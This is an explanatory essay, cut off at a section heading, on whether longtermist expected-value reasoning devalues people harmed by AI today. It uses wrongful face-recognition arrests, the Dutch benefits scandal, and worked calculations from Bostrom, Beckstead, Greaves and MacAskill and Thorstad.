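# The charge that longtermist expected-value reasoning devalues the present victims of AI

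## Background: present harms, future people and the two camps

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better should be one of humanity's main moral priorities today. Many longtermists rank a catastrophe caused by AI among the largest threats to that future. Critics, including philosophers and scholars of AI's social effects, object that longtermist reasoning makes the people AI harms today count for almost nothing. This dispute in moral philosophy also matters in practice, because funders, researchers and governments have to choose which of AI's dangers to work on first.

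In July 2025 officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, after face-recognition software linked her photograph to bank thefts in North Dakota. She had never been to North Dakota, and she spent about six months in detention, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Suppose a donor can either pay for work that would spare one person half a year in detention and the loss of her home, or give the same sum to research that lowers the chance of human extinction by, say, one part in a billion. The research would almost certainly have no effect that anyone could identify. A longtermist may still recommend it, because extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all the generations that might have followed. Critics think the reasoning behind this recommendation is mistaken, though they disagree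 about where it goes wrong.

### The terms of the argument

The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Take two rescue plans:

Plan A saves 10 people for certain, so its expected value is 1 × 10 = 10 lives. Plan B has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20 lives.

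Plan B has twice the expected value, although it has a 99% chance of saving no one. Choosing the higher expected value is hard to fault when such choices come up repeatedly, because over a thousand such emergencies Plan B would save about 20,000 people and Plan A 10,000. It is less obvious that the same rule suits a gamble that humanity takes only once.

Many longtermist expected-value calculations use total utilitarianism to value outcomes. Under this theory, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, summed over everyone who ever lives. A year of happiness is worth the same whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. An extra happy person also adds to the total, so an outcome can be better because more people exist in it, even though the extra people would not otherwise have existed to miss out.

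An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The latter includes disasters that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Advanced AI could cause either outcome, since a system beyond human control might kill everyone or leave people alive with no further say in their own affairs.

Strong longtermism goes further than longtermism. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines it as the view that the most important feature of what people do now is its effect on the far future, meaning everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as a hundred years from now. Greaves and MacAskill's thesis about value is that, in the most important decisions people now face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the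 far future than in the near future. They argue separately for a matching thesis about what people ought to do. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual should spend money that is not tied to a particular cause, and which career to choose. They assume expected value and total utilitarianism as a starting point, and argue that their conclusion survives several ways of relaxing these assumptions. The only controversial assumption they concede may be essential concerns very small probabilities.

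Someone can accept longtermism and reject strong longtermism. For example, a finance minister might want to set aside a fixed share of the budget for people born after 2150 and spend the rest on the living.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where effort or money does the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The pledge does not mention the far future, and a donor who gives only to malaria charities is still an effective altruist. Greaves and MacAskill themselves use malaria bednets, at roughly $4,000 for each life saved, as their benchmark for the good that money can do in the near term.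 Many effective altruists have nevertheless moved into AI safety work, including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September 2026, as Forlini recounts, Trump administration officials were denouncing EA as dangerous and un-American because of its warnings about AI. Their objections concern regulation and American dominance, and have little to do with whether present victims such as Angela Lipps count.

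### Who the present victims are

In this dispute, present victims are people already harmed by AI systems, or by the work of making them, who can be identified individually or as a group. Some of their cases are extensively documented.

Lipps is one. An investigator in West Fargo ran software on the picture from the thief's fake identity card, and it returned Lipps's social media photograph as a possible lead. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then obtained a warrant. Lipps alleges that he did so without a proper investigation, and that she differed from the woman on the banks' surveillance video in build, facial features and tattoos. The prosecution ended on Christmas Eve 2025, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then, she says, she had lost her residence and her car. The software did not cause all six months of her detention,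 because Tennessee held her for part of that time while it resolved alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences.

She sued for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo's former police chief had conceded in March that there were "investigative errors" and that his officers should not have used the face-recognition tool, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). But the city denies all her allegations, and in early December it was asking a federal judge to dismiss the case for good.

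Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, count fourteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has represented some of the victims. One of the fourteen, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over withdrawals from banks in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Most of the others are Black, and Yu and Wessler point to studies that found higher false-match rates for people of colour and for women. Their count is a minimum and omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud at a bank he could show he had not been in. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's suit against the detective go ahead in November 2026,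 holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

In all these cases people could have caught the mistake and didn't. Police policies and official disclaimers commonly warn that a match is only a lead. Yu and Wessler have a decent answer to the objection that these were failures of policing, not AI. They argue that the software finds lookalikes by design, and a lookalike is the kind of wrong suspect who will fool a witness or a detective at the next step.

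The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal was far larger. Over many years the tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, often after treating them as fraudsters, and drove many into debt. A risk-scoring algorithm that used nationality as an input helped officials choose whose applications to check. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the authorities had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These figures cover everyone wronged in the affair, whether software or an official singled them out, so they are an upper limit on the number singled out by the algorithm.

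The Dutch state has had to put a number on suffering, which critics of longtermism sometimes find distasteful. Under its basic formula, a parent receives material damages equal to 25% of the sum by which the authority had disadvantaged them. They also receive €500 in non-material damages for each half-year the trouble lasted, or €10,000 for ten years. Parents receive at least €30,000 even where the formula yields less, and the average award was €40,418. In March, the government told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that it had budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation over several years. The awards to parents account for less than a sixth of that; the operation also covers debts, further damages and support for the children.

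The ministry had finished nearly all its assessments by the end of 2025, but about 8,700 formal objections were still open. In July 2026, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) addressed questions from parliament about a recent ruling by the Council of State and about press reports that some parents might have received too much.

Beyond cases involving arrests and benefits, the present victims of AI include the data labellers and content moderators, in Kenya and elsewhere, who help make AI systems, and users harmed through chatbots.

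### AI ethics and AI safety

The people who study and publicise such cases mostly belong to what this report calls AI ethics, the research and advocacy community centred on harms AI does now, such as bias, exploitation and surveillance. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the community to work on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. Its members tend to see a biased system as a symptom of an unequal society, and to hold developers responsible for what they build. Bristow and colleagues describe the values behind its research as egalitarian or prioritarian. Egalitarians object to inequality itself, while prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. On either view, Lipps, who could not raise a $100,000 bond, has a claim that does not depend on how many others are in her position.

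AI safety is the research and advocacy community centred on loss of control and catastrophe from advanced AI. Its central worry is that nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system more capable than its makers will pursue the goals they intended (the control problem). Bristow and colleagues find that its research agenda reflects mainly utilitarian values, with concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, and a preference for technical solutions. Many of its recruits came from effective altruism, but plenty of people in AI safety are not longtermists. Their concern does not require longtermism, because someone who expects dangerous systems within a decade or two can fear for her own life and her children's. Many members of the public also worry about extinction. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk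 of destroying humanity.

Bristow and colleagues describe the two-camp picture in order to criticize it, and they have a point. Some people belong to both communities, and the two communities support many of the same proposals. Both want regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. The labels "safety" and "ethics" are also misleading, since a false arrest is a safety matter for the person arrested and longtermism is itself a position in ethics. But the hostility between the camps is real. It became widely visible in March 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems drew angry replies from researchers who thought it overlooked harms already under way.

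Much of this hostility comes from a factual disagreement. AI safety researchers generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that humans cannot control. Many people in AI ethics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, or that it is impossible. A critic who holds this second view could accept the longtermist's moral theory and still make the same complaint, because she sees no real risk of extinction to weigh against the harm to Lipps.

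### What "devalue" can mean

The charge that longtermists devalue present victims can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The charge may be about moral weight. Giving a person less moral weight means counting a harm to her for less than the same harm to someone else, as a racist does, or an official who discounts harm to foreigners. Total utilitarianism rules this out in theory, since six months in jail subtract as much from the total in 2025 as they would in 2925. Anyone who presses the charge in this sense has to show that longtermists depart from their own theory, or that the theory leads to unequal treatment in some other way. A more modest complaint is that equal weight is little consolation to a person whose harm is too small a part of the total ever to change the answer.

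A funder gives a cause lower priority when she decides that the next dollar or hour does more good elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill openly rank near-term causes lower in this sense. They deny that the benefits available in the near future are small in absolute terms, but claim that far-future benefits are many times larger.

This kind of ranking can be done without considering future people. At $4,000 a life, the $10 million that Lipps wants from Fargo would buy enough bednets to save about 2,500 people now living. Yet nobody concludes that the judge should send the money to a malaria charity, because if her allegations are true, the city owes it to her regardless of how much good it could do elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about spending concerns money that is not already owed to someone. A critic can reply that much of what philanthropists classify as "present harms of AI" is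 unpaid debt, owed by the companies and governments that did the damage, and should never have been ranked.

Finally, diversion means that attention or money actually moves away from present victims. This is a causal claim about regulators, universities, newspapers and funders. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers in AI ethics make this claim, and some in AI safety dispute that their side has the larger share of resources in the first place. Diversion could happen even if every longtermist gave Lipps her full moral weight, because an editor with one free page may find extinction the better story. It could also fail to happen, since a philosopher can rank wrongful arrests last without reducing the ACLU's funding.

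In practice, people often conflate these meanings. A critic cites grants and headlines, which are evidence about whether money and attention are being diverted, and concludes that longtermists do not care about the victims, which is an accusation about moral weight. The longtermist answers that everyone counts equally in her theory, which may well be true but is not evidence of where the grants went.

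## How the arithmetic makes present harm look small

Longtermists rank causes by estimating how many people could live in the future, then multiplying by how much an action raises the probability that those people will live and by the value of each life. If a future life is worth as much as a present one, the last factor drops out and the result is a number of lives saved. The number of possible future people is so large that the product can be large even when the action will almost certainly make no difference.

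### Bostrom's numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for many years, spread the idea through three papers. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he argued that our instincts about danger come from disasters that humanity has lived through many times, such as car accidents, the Bhopal gas leak, wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. These were tragic for the people immediately affected, he wrote, but even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

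Critics have quoted the phrase against him ever since. In context, he was talking about what has changed humanity's long-run prospects, and on that point his claim is hard to dispute. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, but within a few centuries the population was larger than before. Still, the critics have not simply misread him, because on a scale where the thousands of deaths at Bhopal are a ripple, Angela Lipps's six months in jail will not register.

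*Astronomical Waste* (2003) used much larger numbers. Bostrom took the local supercluster to hold about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars, and supposed that a future civilisation could use their energy to run conscious minds on computers. He divided the available computing power by what one human brain might need, and estimated that it could support about 10³⁸ lives per century. He concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about whether humanity ever settles space than about when, and that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. He presented both conclusions as implications of utilitarianism.

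The cleanest version of the calculation is in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), because there Bostrom first leaves out space travel and digital minds. It goes like this:

- If a billion people live at any one time, for the billion years that Earth may stay habitable, and each lives 100 years, the future holds 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.
- One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million.
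- Lowering existential risk by that much is therefore worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal has 43,753 recognised victims. Even if the tax office had killed every one of them, the tiny reduction in risk would outweigh their deaths by 100,000,000 to 43,753, or about 2,300 to one. If each victim instead lost the equivalent of ten years from a hundred-year life, the ratio would be about 23,000 to one. A cut in existential risk of roughly four chances in a trillion would be enough to match 43,753 deaths.

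These ratios compare the size of a harm with the size of a benefit, but a donor needs to know what her money would change in each case. It might be cheap to prevent the next benefits scandal and impossible to raise the chance of survival by even four in a trillion. With ratios like these, though, the present-day option would have to be thousands of times cheaper to be the better choice.

Bostrom then goes further. He puts the capacity of a technologically mature civilisation at 10⁵⁴ years of life for simulated human brains, which makes 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, and gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right. Even so, he says, a cut in existential risk of 10⁻²⁰ (a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point) has the value of a billion lives a hundred billion times over, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give a different answer:

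10⁵² lives × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

So the published sentence understates the result by a factor of ten billion. (Mistaking the 10⁵⁴ life-years for lives gives 10³², and an even bigger gap.) The error works against Bostrom's own case, so it doesn't directly help his critics. But it is strange that a mistake of ten orders of magnitude makes no difference to the conclusion. On either figure, the reduction in risk is worth more than the lives of everybody now on Earth, and no fact about present victims could change that.

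### The assumptions behind the sum

Bostrom's multiplication depends on moral assumptions as well as arithmetic. Beckstead (2013) distinguished four of these assumptions in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University.

Additionality holds that a period of history in which people live good lives is better than a period in which nothing of value happens. This assumption is why the sum includes the 10¹⁶ lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who holds this view can reply that if humanity dies out, the unborn lose nothing, because they never exist. Extinction would then be terrible for the eight billion or so people it killed, and the calculation would count only them.

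Period Independence holds that how much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods. This lets the longtermist add up the value of ten million centuries and count the last as fully as the first. The assumption is natural but open to doubt, because perhaps another century adds little after a million flourishing ones. Beckstead spends a chapter on theories in which the value of further flourishing shrinks or reaches a limit, and argues that they have other, worse problems.

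Temporal Impartiality holds that the date of a period makes no difference to its value. In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider a case in which population and welfare stay constant forever, but welfare counts for 1% less with each year of delay. Everything after the first hundred years is then worth a bit more than half as much as the first hundred years. (They put it at about a third, which is nearer to its share of the whole.) Even this modest discount stops the far future from dominating. But hardly any moral philosopher defends discounting welfare merely because it comes later, and doing so at this rate would have the odd result that a death in 2500 matters less than a hundredth as much as the same death today.

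Under Risk Neutrality, a gamble is worth exactly its expected value, so a longtermist can treat a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ people as equal to saving a hundred million people for certain. Applying the principle to tiny probabilities raises a separate problem, which Beckstead himself treats as an unsolved paradox.

None of the four says that a person alive now counts for less than a person in the year 5000. When Beckstead calls the far future overwhelmingly important, he means in terms of good and bad consequences for the world in general, and he sets other moral considerations aside. What a city owes a woman it wrongly jailed may be one of those considerations. His thesis is compatible with the city meeting that obligation, but it doesn't establish how much weight the obligation should have.

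### What a hundred dollars buys

Bostrom's risk reductions are hypothetical, and he does not say what one would cost. Greaves and MacAskill tried to estimate that cost in 2021. Because they use money as the common unit, their figures bear more directly on what a funder should do.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that there will be 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Settling the solar system would raise this to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds can be conscious. The largest scenarios make up most of the expected total even when they are unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the galaxy still adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They acknowledge that this may look like science fiction, so they repeat every calculation with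 a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and with a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ that gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" cites a survey in which 352 leading AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an existential catastrophe from human-level machines, but it uses a much lower figure of 0.1% over the coming century. It then estimates that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying 0.1% by 1% gives an absolute reduction in risk of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that is a billion lives for $1 billion, or 100 lives for $100.

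The table also gives their figures for two other risks. For comparison, their bednet benchmark of $4,000 per life saved equals 0.025 lives per $100.

| Lives saved in expectation per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
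| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

In the last column, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, asteroid detection is far less cost-effective than bednets and pandemic prevention is slightly less so. Only AI safety still beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000. Yet the evidence for AI is the weakest of the three. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The claim that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes is their own judgment. It also dates from a time when the only major foundation working on the problem was spending less than $30 million a year on it, and they say this neglect is crucial to the argument. The field has since attracted far more money, so the next billion should achieve less.

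On the restricted estimate, the expected benefit of about $44,000 of AI safety spending would outweigh the harm of the entire Dutch scandal, even if one counts each recognised parent as a death. On the main estimate, less than a thousandth of a cent would be enough. The Dutch owe the €11.3 billion they have budgeted for redress, so accepting these figures doesn't require concluding that the money is wasted. Still, someone who works with such families would understandably find the calculation grotesque.

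Greaves and MacAskill also show what it would take to reverse their result. If they keep the restricted estimate but lower the chance of an AI catastrophe to 0.001%, and assume that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets do. They consider this combination unreasonable, though they admit that the matter is contentious. Many people in AI ethics would find a 0.001% chance of catastrophe about right, or even too high. The longtermist can't settle the disagreement by pointing to the size of the future, because the critic doubts the other factors.

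### Ignoring the first hundred years

The 2019 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" gives this charge strong support. In it, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people evaluating actions can "in the first instance often simply ignore all the effects" of the first 100, or even 1,000, years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". The harm AI does to people alive today falls within that period.

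Critics have sometimes misrepresented what Greaves and MacAskill say about near-term effects. The essay *against longtermism* presents strong longtermism as a philosophy on which one should simply ignore the consequences of one's actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years, omitting the qualifiers "in the first instance" and "often". Greaves and MacAskill describe shortlisting options by their far-future effects, then using near-term effects to choose among them. This is milder than ignoring the present, but a programme for victims of face-recognition errors would still have to get onto the shortlist because of its effects on people after 2119.

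The 2021 version drops both sentences. Greaves and MacAskill now make a similar but softer claim that, where their thesis holds, far-future effects alone are enough "in the first instance" to pick out the options that come close to the best. They also narrow the thesis from "a wide class of decision situations" in 2019 to only the most important ones in 2021. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, quote the headline claim from a 2023 text of the paper, where the far future is still "the most important feature of our actions today". They also point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, and that there is a gap between it and the more expansive view.

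One substantive change in the 2021 revision matters for present victims. Greaves and MacAskill now compare near-future benefits with the best far-future benefits that society can get without net harm in the near future, so their argument no longer needs any option that leaves the present worse off overall. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because "net" permits harm to some people now if others gain more. The other revisions are mostly to the wording. Whether or not anyone says so, near-term effects can do little except break ties if a hundred dollars saves 100 lives in the far future and 0.025 in the near term.

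### How long would the benefit last?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of longtermism's moral framework but disputes its numbers. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing existential risk, starting from Bostrom's simple case.

The 10¹⁶ lives in that case will exist only if humanity survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Lowering the risk of extinction this century does not secure all of them, because humanity must also survive every later century. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, slightly above the one in six that Toby Ord gave for the coming hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). The chance of lasting a billion years is then 0.8 to the power of ten million, a decimal with nearly a million zeros before the first nonzero digit. For that chance to be even one in a hundred million, the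 risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century.

One can redo Bostrom's sum with this in mind. At a constant risk of 20% per century, people who survive the present century can expect five centuries in all, counting this one. (In general the expected number is one divided by the risk.) Bostrom's billion people at a time make a billion lives per century, so five billion lives are at stake rather than 10¹⁶. A reduction of one in a hundred million in this century's risk is then worth

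5 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 50 lives.

The figure has fallen from a hundred million lives to 50, which also reverses the comparison with the Dutch scandal. Fifty lives of 100 years total 5,000 years of life, and the scandal did more harm than that if each of the 43,753 parents lost the equivalent of more than six weeks of life.

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad shows more generally that if the risk per century is constant, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth exactly one extra century of human life, however high the risk is. Doubling the risk per century doubles the amount there is to remove but halves the length of the future humanity would gain, so the two effects cancel. This is awkward for longtermists, who often argue that their cause is urgent because the present is so dangerous. If that level of danger is permanent, preventing it this century has ordinary rather than astronomical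 value.

AI safety can still beat bednets if the risk stays constant at 20% per century. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk by one in 100,000. Assuming ten billion lives per century, the expected benefit is about 0.05 lives per $100, down from 100 on their restricted estimate. That is still about twice the 0.025 lives per $100 from bednets, the best proven charity. Strong longtermism fails on these numbers because it requires far-future benefits to be many times larger, but a funder who cares about AI catastrophe could accept the result.

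Longtermists reasonably reply that the risk need not stay constant. Under what they call the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, with powerful weapons and little wisdom, and will be much safer if it survives. If the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every century after that, the same $100 saves around 10,000 lives, restoring the astronomical value. But the figure drops to about 140 lives if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, and to about 0.2 if it lasts fifty.

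Some longtermists argue that space settlement would make risk fall so far and so soon, since no single asteroid or virus could destroy people on many worlds. Thorstad doubts that settlement would come early enough, and it offers little protection from a hostile AI that can travel too. Others expect advanced AI, if it goes well, to help manage every other danger. That is possible, but it makes the value of AI safety depend on a very optimistic view of what safe AI would do. Any institution or technology would struggle to cut risk from one in five to one in a million.

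The longtermist can answer that she needs only to give the time of perils some chance of being real. With 1% credence that the risk falls to one in a million after this century, the expected benefit is still about 100 lives per $100. This is Greaves and MacAskill's point about the largest scenario dominating the average, applied to time instead of space, and the arithmetic is correct. But much of the case now depends on one hopeful possibility. Thorstad's objection does not refute the calculation, but it leaves longtermists to justify giving some chance to a specific and rather lucky future, when Bostrom's version seemed to need only a habitable planet.

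Another weak point is the assumption that people will keep filling whatever space they have. Thorstad objects that populations do not reliably grow to the limit, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves mention the conjecture that the population may peak around 2100 and then fall indefinitely because richer societies have fewer children.

### Whether anyone can aim that far

This arithmetic assumes that people can lower the risk on purpose, which a critic may doubt. Most effects of most actions seem to fade, or to become so tangled with other causes that nobody could say whether they did good. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the claim that the expected difference between two options shrinks so quickly with time that near-term effects decide which option is better.

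Longtermists accept that the effects of many decisions fade over time, but they deny this for the decisions they care about because some states of the world persist. If humanity dies out, it will almost certainly not evolve again, and a regime run by a superintelligent machine might last as long as civilisation does, since the machine could copy itself and watch everyone. When the world is about to settle into one such state or another, a small influence now has lasting effects. The logic is sound, and it explains why longtermists concentrate on extinction and AI rather than on, say, better schools. But survival is a persistent state only if later risks are low, so the argument again depends on optimism about those risks.

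A permanent effect could also be harmful. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly out of concern about the dangers of AI, and it went on to speed up the race they were worried about. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is fair, but "more likely" may mean only slightly more likely. Suppose a programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 2% of what it would be if success were certain. This reduces the restricted estimate to 2 lives per $100, which is still far above bednets. It reduces the constant-risk figure from 0.05, which is above bednets, to 0.001, which is well below them. On these inputs, AI safety therefore falls behind bednets only if both objections apply.

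Greaves and MacAskill raise a deeper version of the worry. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably have overlooked science and might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force. People today may be missing something equally important. They answer that a decider can include a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", and that her decision can still be rational given what she knew. This is a reasonable defence of the decider, but it gives less reason to trust her estimates. Someone who has to choose between helping a wrongly arrested person and acting on a figure of one in 100,000 may want to know how good the estimates are.

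Longtermists also argue that if no present project can reliably improve the far future, society could pay for research to find one, or save the money in a fund until an opportunity appears. To defeat this argument, a critic must show that nothing available now or later would work, which is very hard to do and may be an unfair demand. If the mere possibility of a better project later is enough to win the argument, present victims could wait a long time for help.

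### Equal weight, and outnumbered

If we grant the longtermist her numbers, she can still say that she has devalued no one. Bostrom gives this defence in an interview reproduced in Little Green Footballs' *We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction*. He compares distance in time with distance in space: many people think that where somebody lives makes no fundamental moral difference, and one might equally say the same of when they live. On this view, Lipps, a woman in Lagos and a woman born in the year 9000 each count for one, and the future carries so much weight because a great many people have not been born yet.

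This fully answers the charge about moral weight, since halving the weight of everyone alive today would require an extra factor that Bostrom, Beckstead and Greaves and MacAskill all leave out. The defence even puts some pressure on the critic. Anyone who thinks that the living should count for more has to say how much more, and why the reason would not also allow a Dutch official to favour the Dutch. (Some longtermists do go on to rank present lives by their effects on the future, which is a separate matter and harder to defend.)

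Giving people equal weight does not make the estimates reliable. It also doesn't justify putting possible people into the same sum as actual ones, which Additionality is meant to justify. It is not obvious that someone who will never exist has a complaint, as a person the police have jailed by mistake does. Nor does equal weight justify weighing one person's serious harm against small chances added up across vast numbers of people, which many non-utilitarians reject.

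Equal weight may be worth little to someone who always loses. If the Dutch scandal had a thousand times as many victims, nearly 44 million, and every one were counted as a death, Bostrom's one chance in a hundred million would still outweigh it by more than two to one. The victims are like a permanent minority in a democracy, whose votes are counted correctly but who never win an election. Most democracies give such minorities rights that the majority cannot vote away, but the formula includes no such protection.

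## Ranking lives by their effects on the future

A longtermist can count every life equally and still think it more important to save some people than others, because of what the survivors will do. A surgeon who lives will save patients, and those patients will work, raise children and pay taxes. If such effects continue for centuries, they may outweigh the benefit to the surgeon herself. Nick Beckstead drew this kind of conclusion about whole countries in his 2013 dissertation. Critics have since quoted the few sentences in which he did so as evidence that longtermism devalues the poor.

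### The passage on page 11

Beckstead introduces the idea with the example of curing a child's blindness. The obvious benefit is that the child can see, but his parents also get back some of their time, his school spends less on him, and he grows up to be a more productive worker. These people affect others in turn. Beckstead calls these indirect consequences ripple effects. Many economies have grown exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, and he suggests that growth may compound such gains over time. If it does so for long enough, the gains to later generations could far exceed the gain to the child.

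On pages 10 and 11 he asks what would follow for people who want to do good. The best ways of improving the far future may be narrowly targeted, like deflecting an asteroid, or broad, like better education, which works through ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. If they are broad, altruists need to know which good deeds have the largest ripple effects. His first example is factory farming. He believes that sparing animals from it does very little for the far future, so he now ranks that cause much lower relative to others than he used to.

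He writes that, by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life in a rich country is about as important as saving one in a poor country. But it now seems "more plausible" to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important", other things being equal, because richer countries innovate substantially more and their workers are much more productive.

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

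1. The importance of an act depends on all its good and bad consequences for the world, however distant.
2. Most of the consequences of saving a life are ripple effects, and only a small part is the benefit to the person saved.
3. The ripples spread largely through innovation and economic output, and they are good on balance.
4. People in rich countries contribute more to both innovation and output.
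5. So if the cost and the direct benefit are the same, it is more important to save a life in a rich country.

This ranking does not imply that a rich person has more intrinsic worth than a poor one. It depends on some large claims about how the world works as well as Beckstead's four assumptions about value.

A calculation later in Beckstead's dissertation allows a rough estimate of the ripple effects of a single life, which he doesn't estimate himself. He supposes that if humanity developed one year faster over the next century, the risk of extinction in a nuclear war would fall by 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. He takes the future's expected length to be ten billion years, so the faster development would add 100 expected years of civilisation (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁰).

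Suppose that a billion workers in rich countries produce nearly all the world's progress, in equal shares, and that a woman whose life someone saves will work for another 40 years. It takes a billion worker-years to make one year's progress, and she adds 40, so she speeds up development by 4 × 10⁻⁸ years. At 100 expected years of civilisation for each year of speed-up, her work adds 4 × 10⁻⁶ years, or about two minutes. Two extra minutes for eight billion people come to about 32,000 years of life, compared with the perhaps 50 years she gains herself.

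On these numbers, more than 99% of the value of saving her comes from what she does for civilisation. The inputs are guesses, and Beckstead calls his own part of the calculation speculative. But the calculation shows how someone who values every year of life equally could come to rank people by their output.

### Which way the ripples run

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the ripple effects are good. Beckstead concedes that a similar calculation by someone else might find that a year's faster development shortens humanity's expected future by 100 years. He thinks the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out, but he is open to the net effect being either good or bad. If it is bad, the woman's 40 years of work subtract 32,000 years of life from the future, and the reasoning that ranked her above a poor farmer implies that it would have been better not to save her.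 Most people would sooner give up the idea that ripple effects should decide whom to rescue than accept that conclusion.

Longtermists who fear AI ought to find this especially uncomfortable. Natural risks such as asteroids are small, and most of the danger these longtermists worry about comes from technology. Rich countries developed nuclear weapons, and companies in rich countries build the most powerful AI systems. A longtermist who ranks an AI catastrophe among the largest threats to the future must think that some innovation in rich countries is making the future worse, perhaps much worse, so she can't simply assume that more innovators means a better future.

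A country's productivity is also a doubtful guide to the productivity of its people. A mechanic who moves from a poor country to a rich one can earn several times as much for the same work, so much of the productivity comes from the place and its institutions. Countries' relative wealth also changes. In 1955 South Korea was among the poorest countries in the world, and a funder who ranked lives by national output would have put a Korean child near the bottom. That child would have spent her working life helping to build one of the world's leading technological economies. The argument from long-run growth could even favor saving lives in poor countries. Birth rates are higher there, so a child saved there will probably have more descendants, and if a larger population produces more ideas, she may do more for growth than a child saved in Europe.

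None of this proves that the ripple effects from rich countries are smaller. But Beckstead's two reasons are ones that might come to mind first, and he doesn't go much further. He acknowledges that nobody knows how far into the future the effects of ordinary actions reach, or how positive they are.

### What Beckstead set aside

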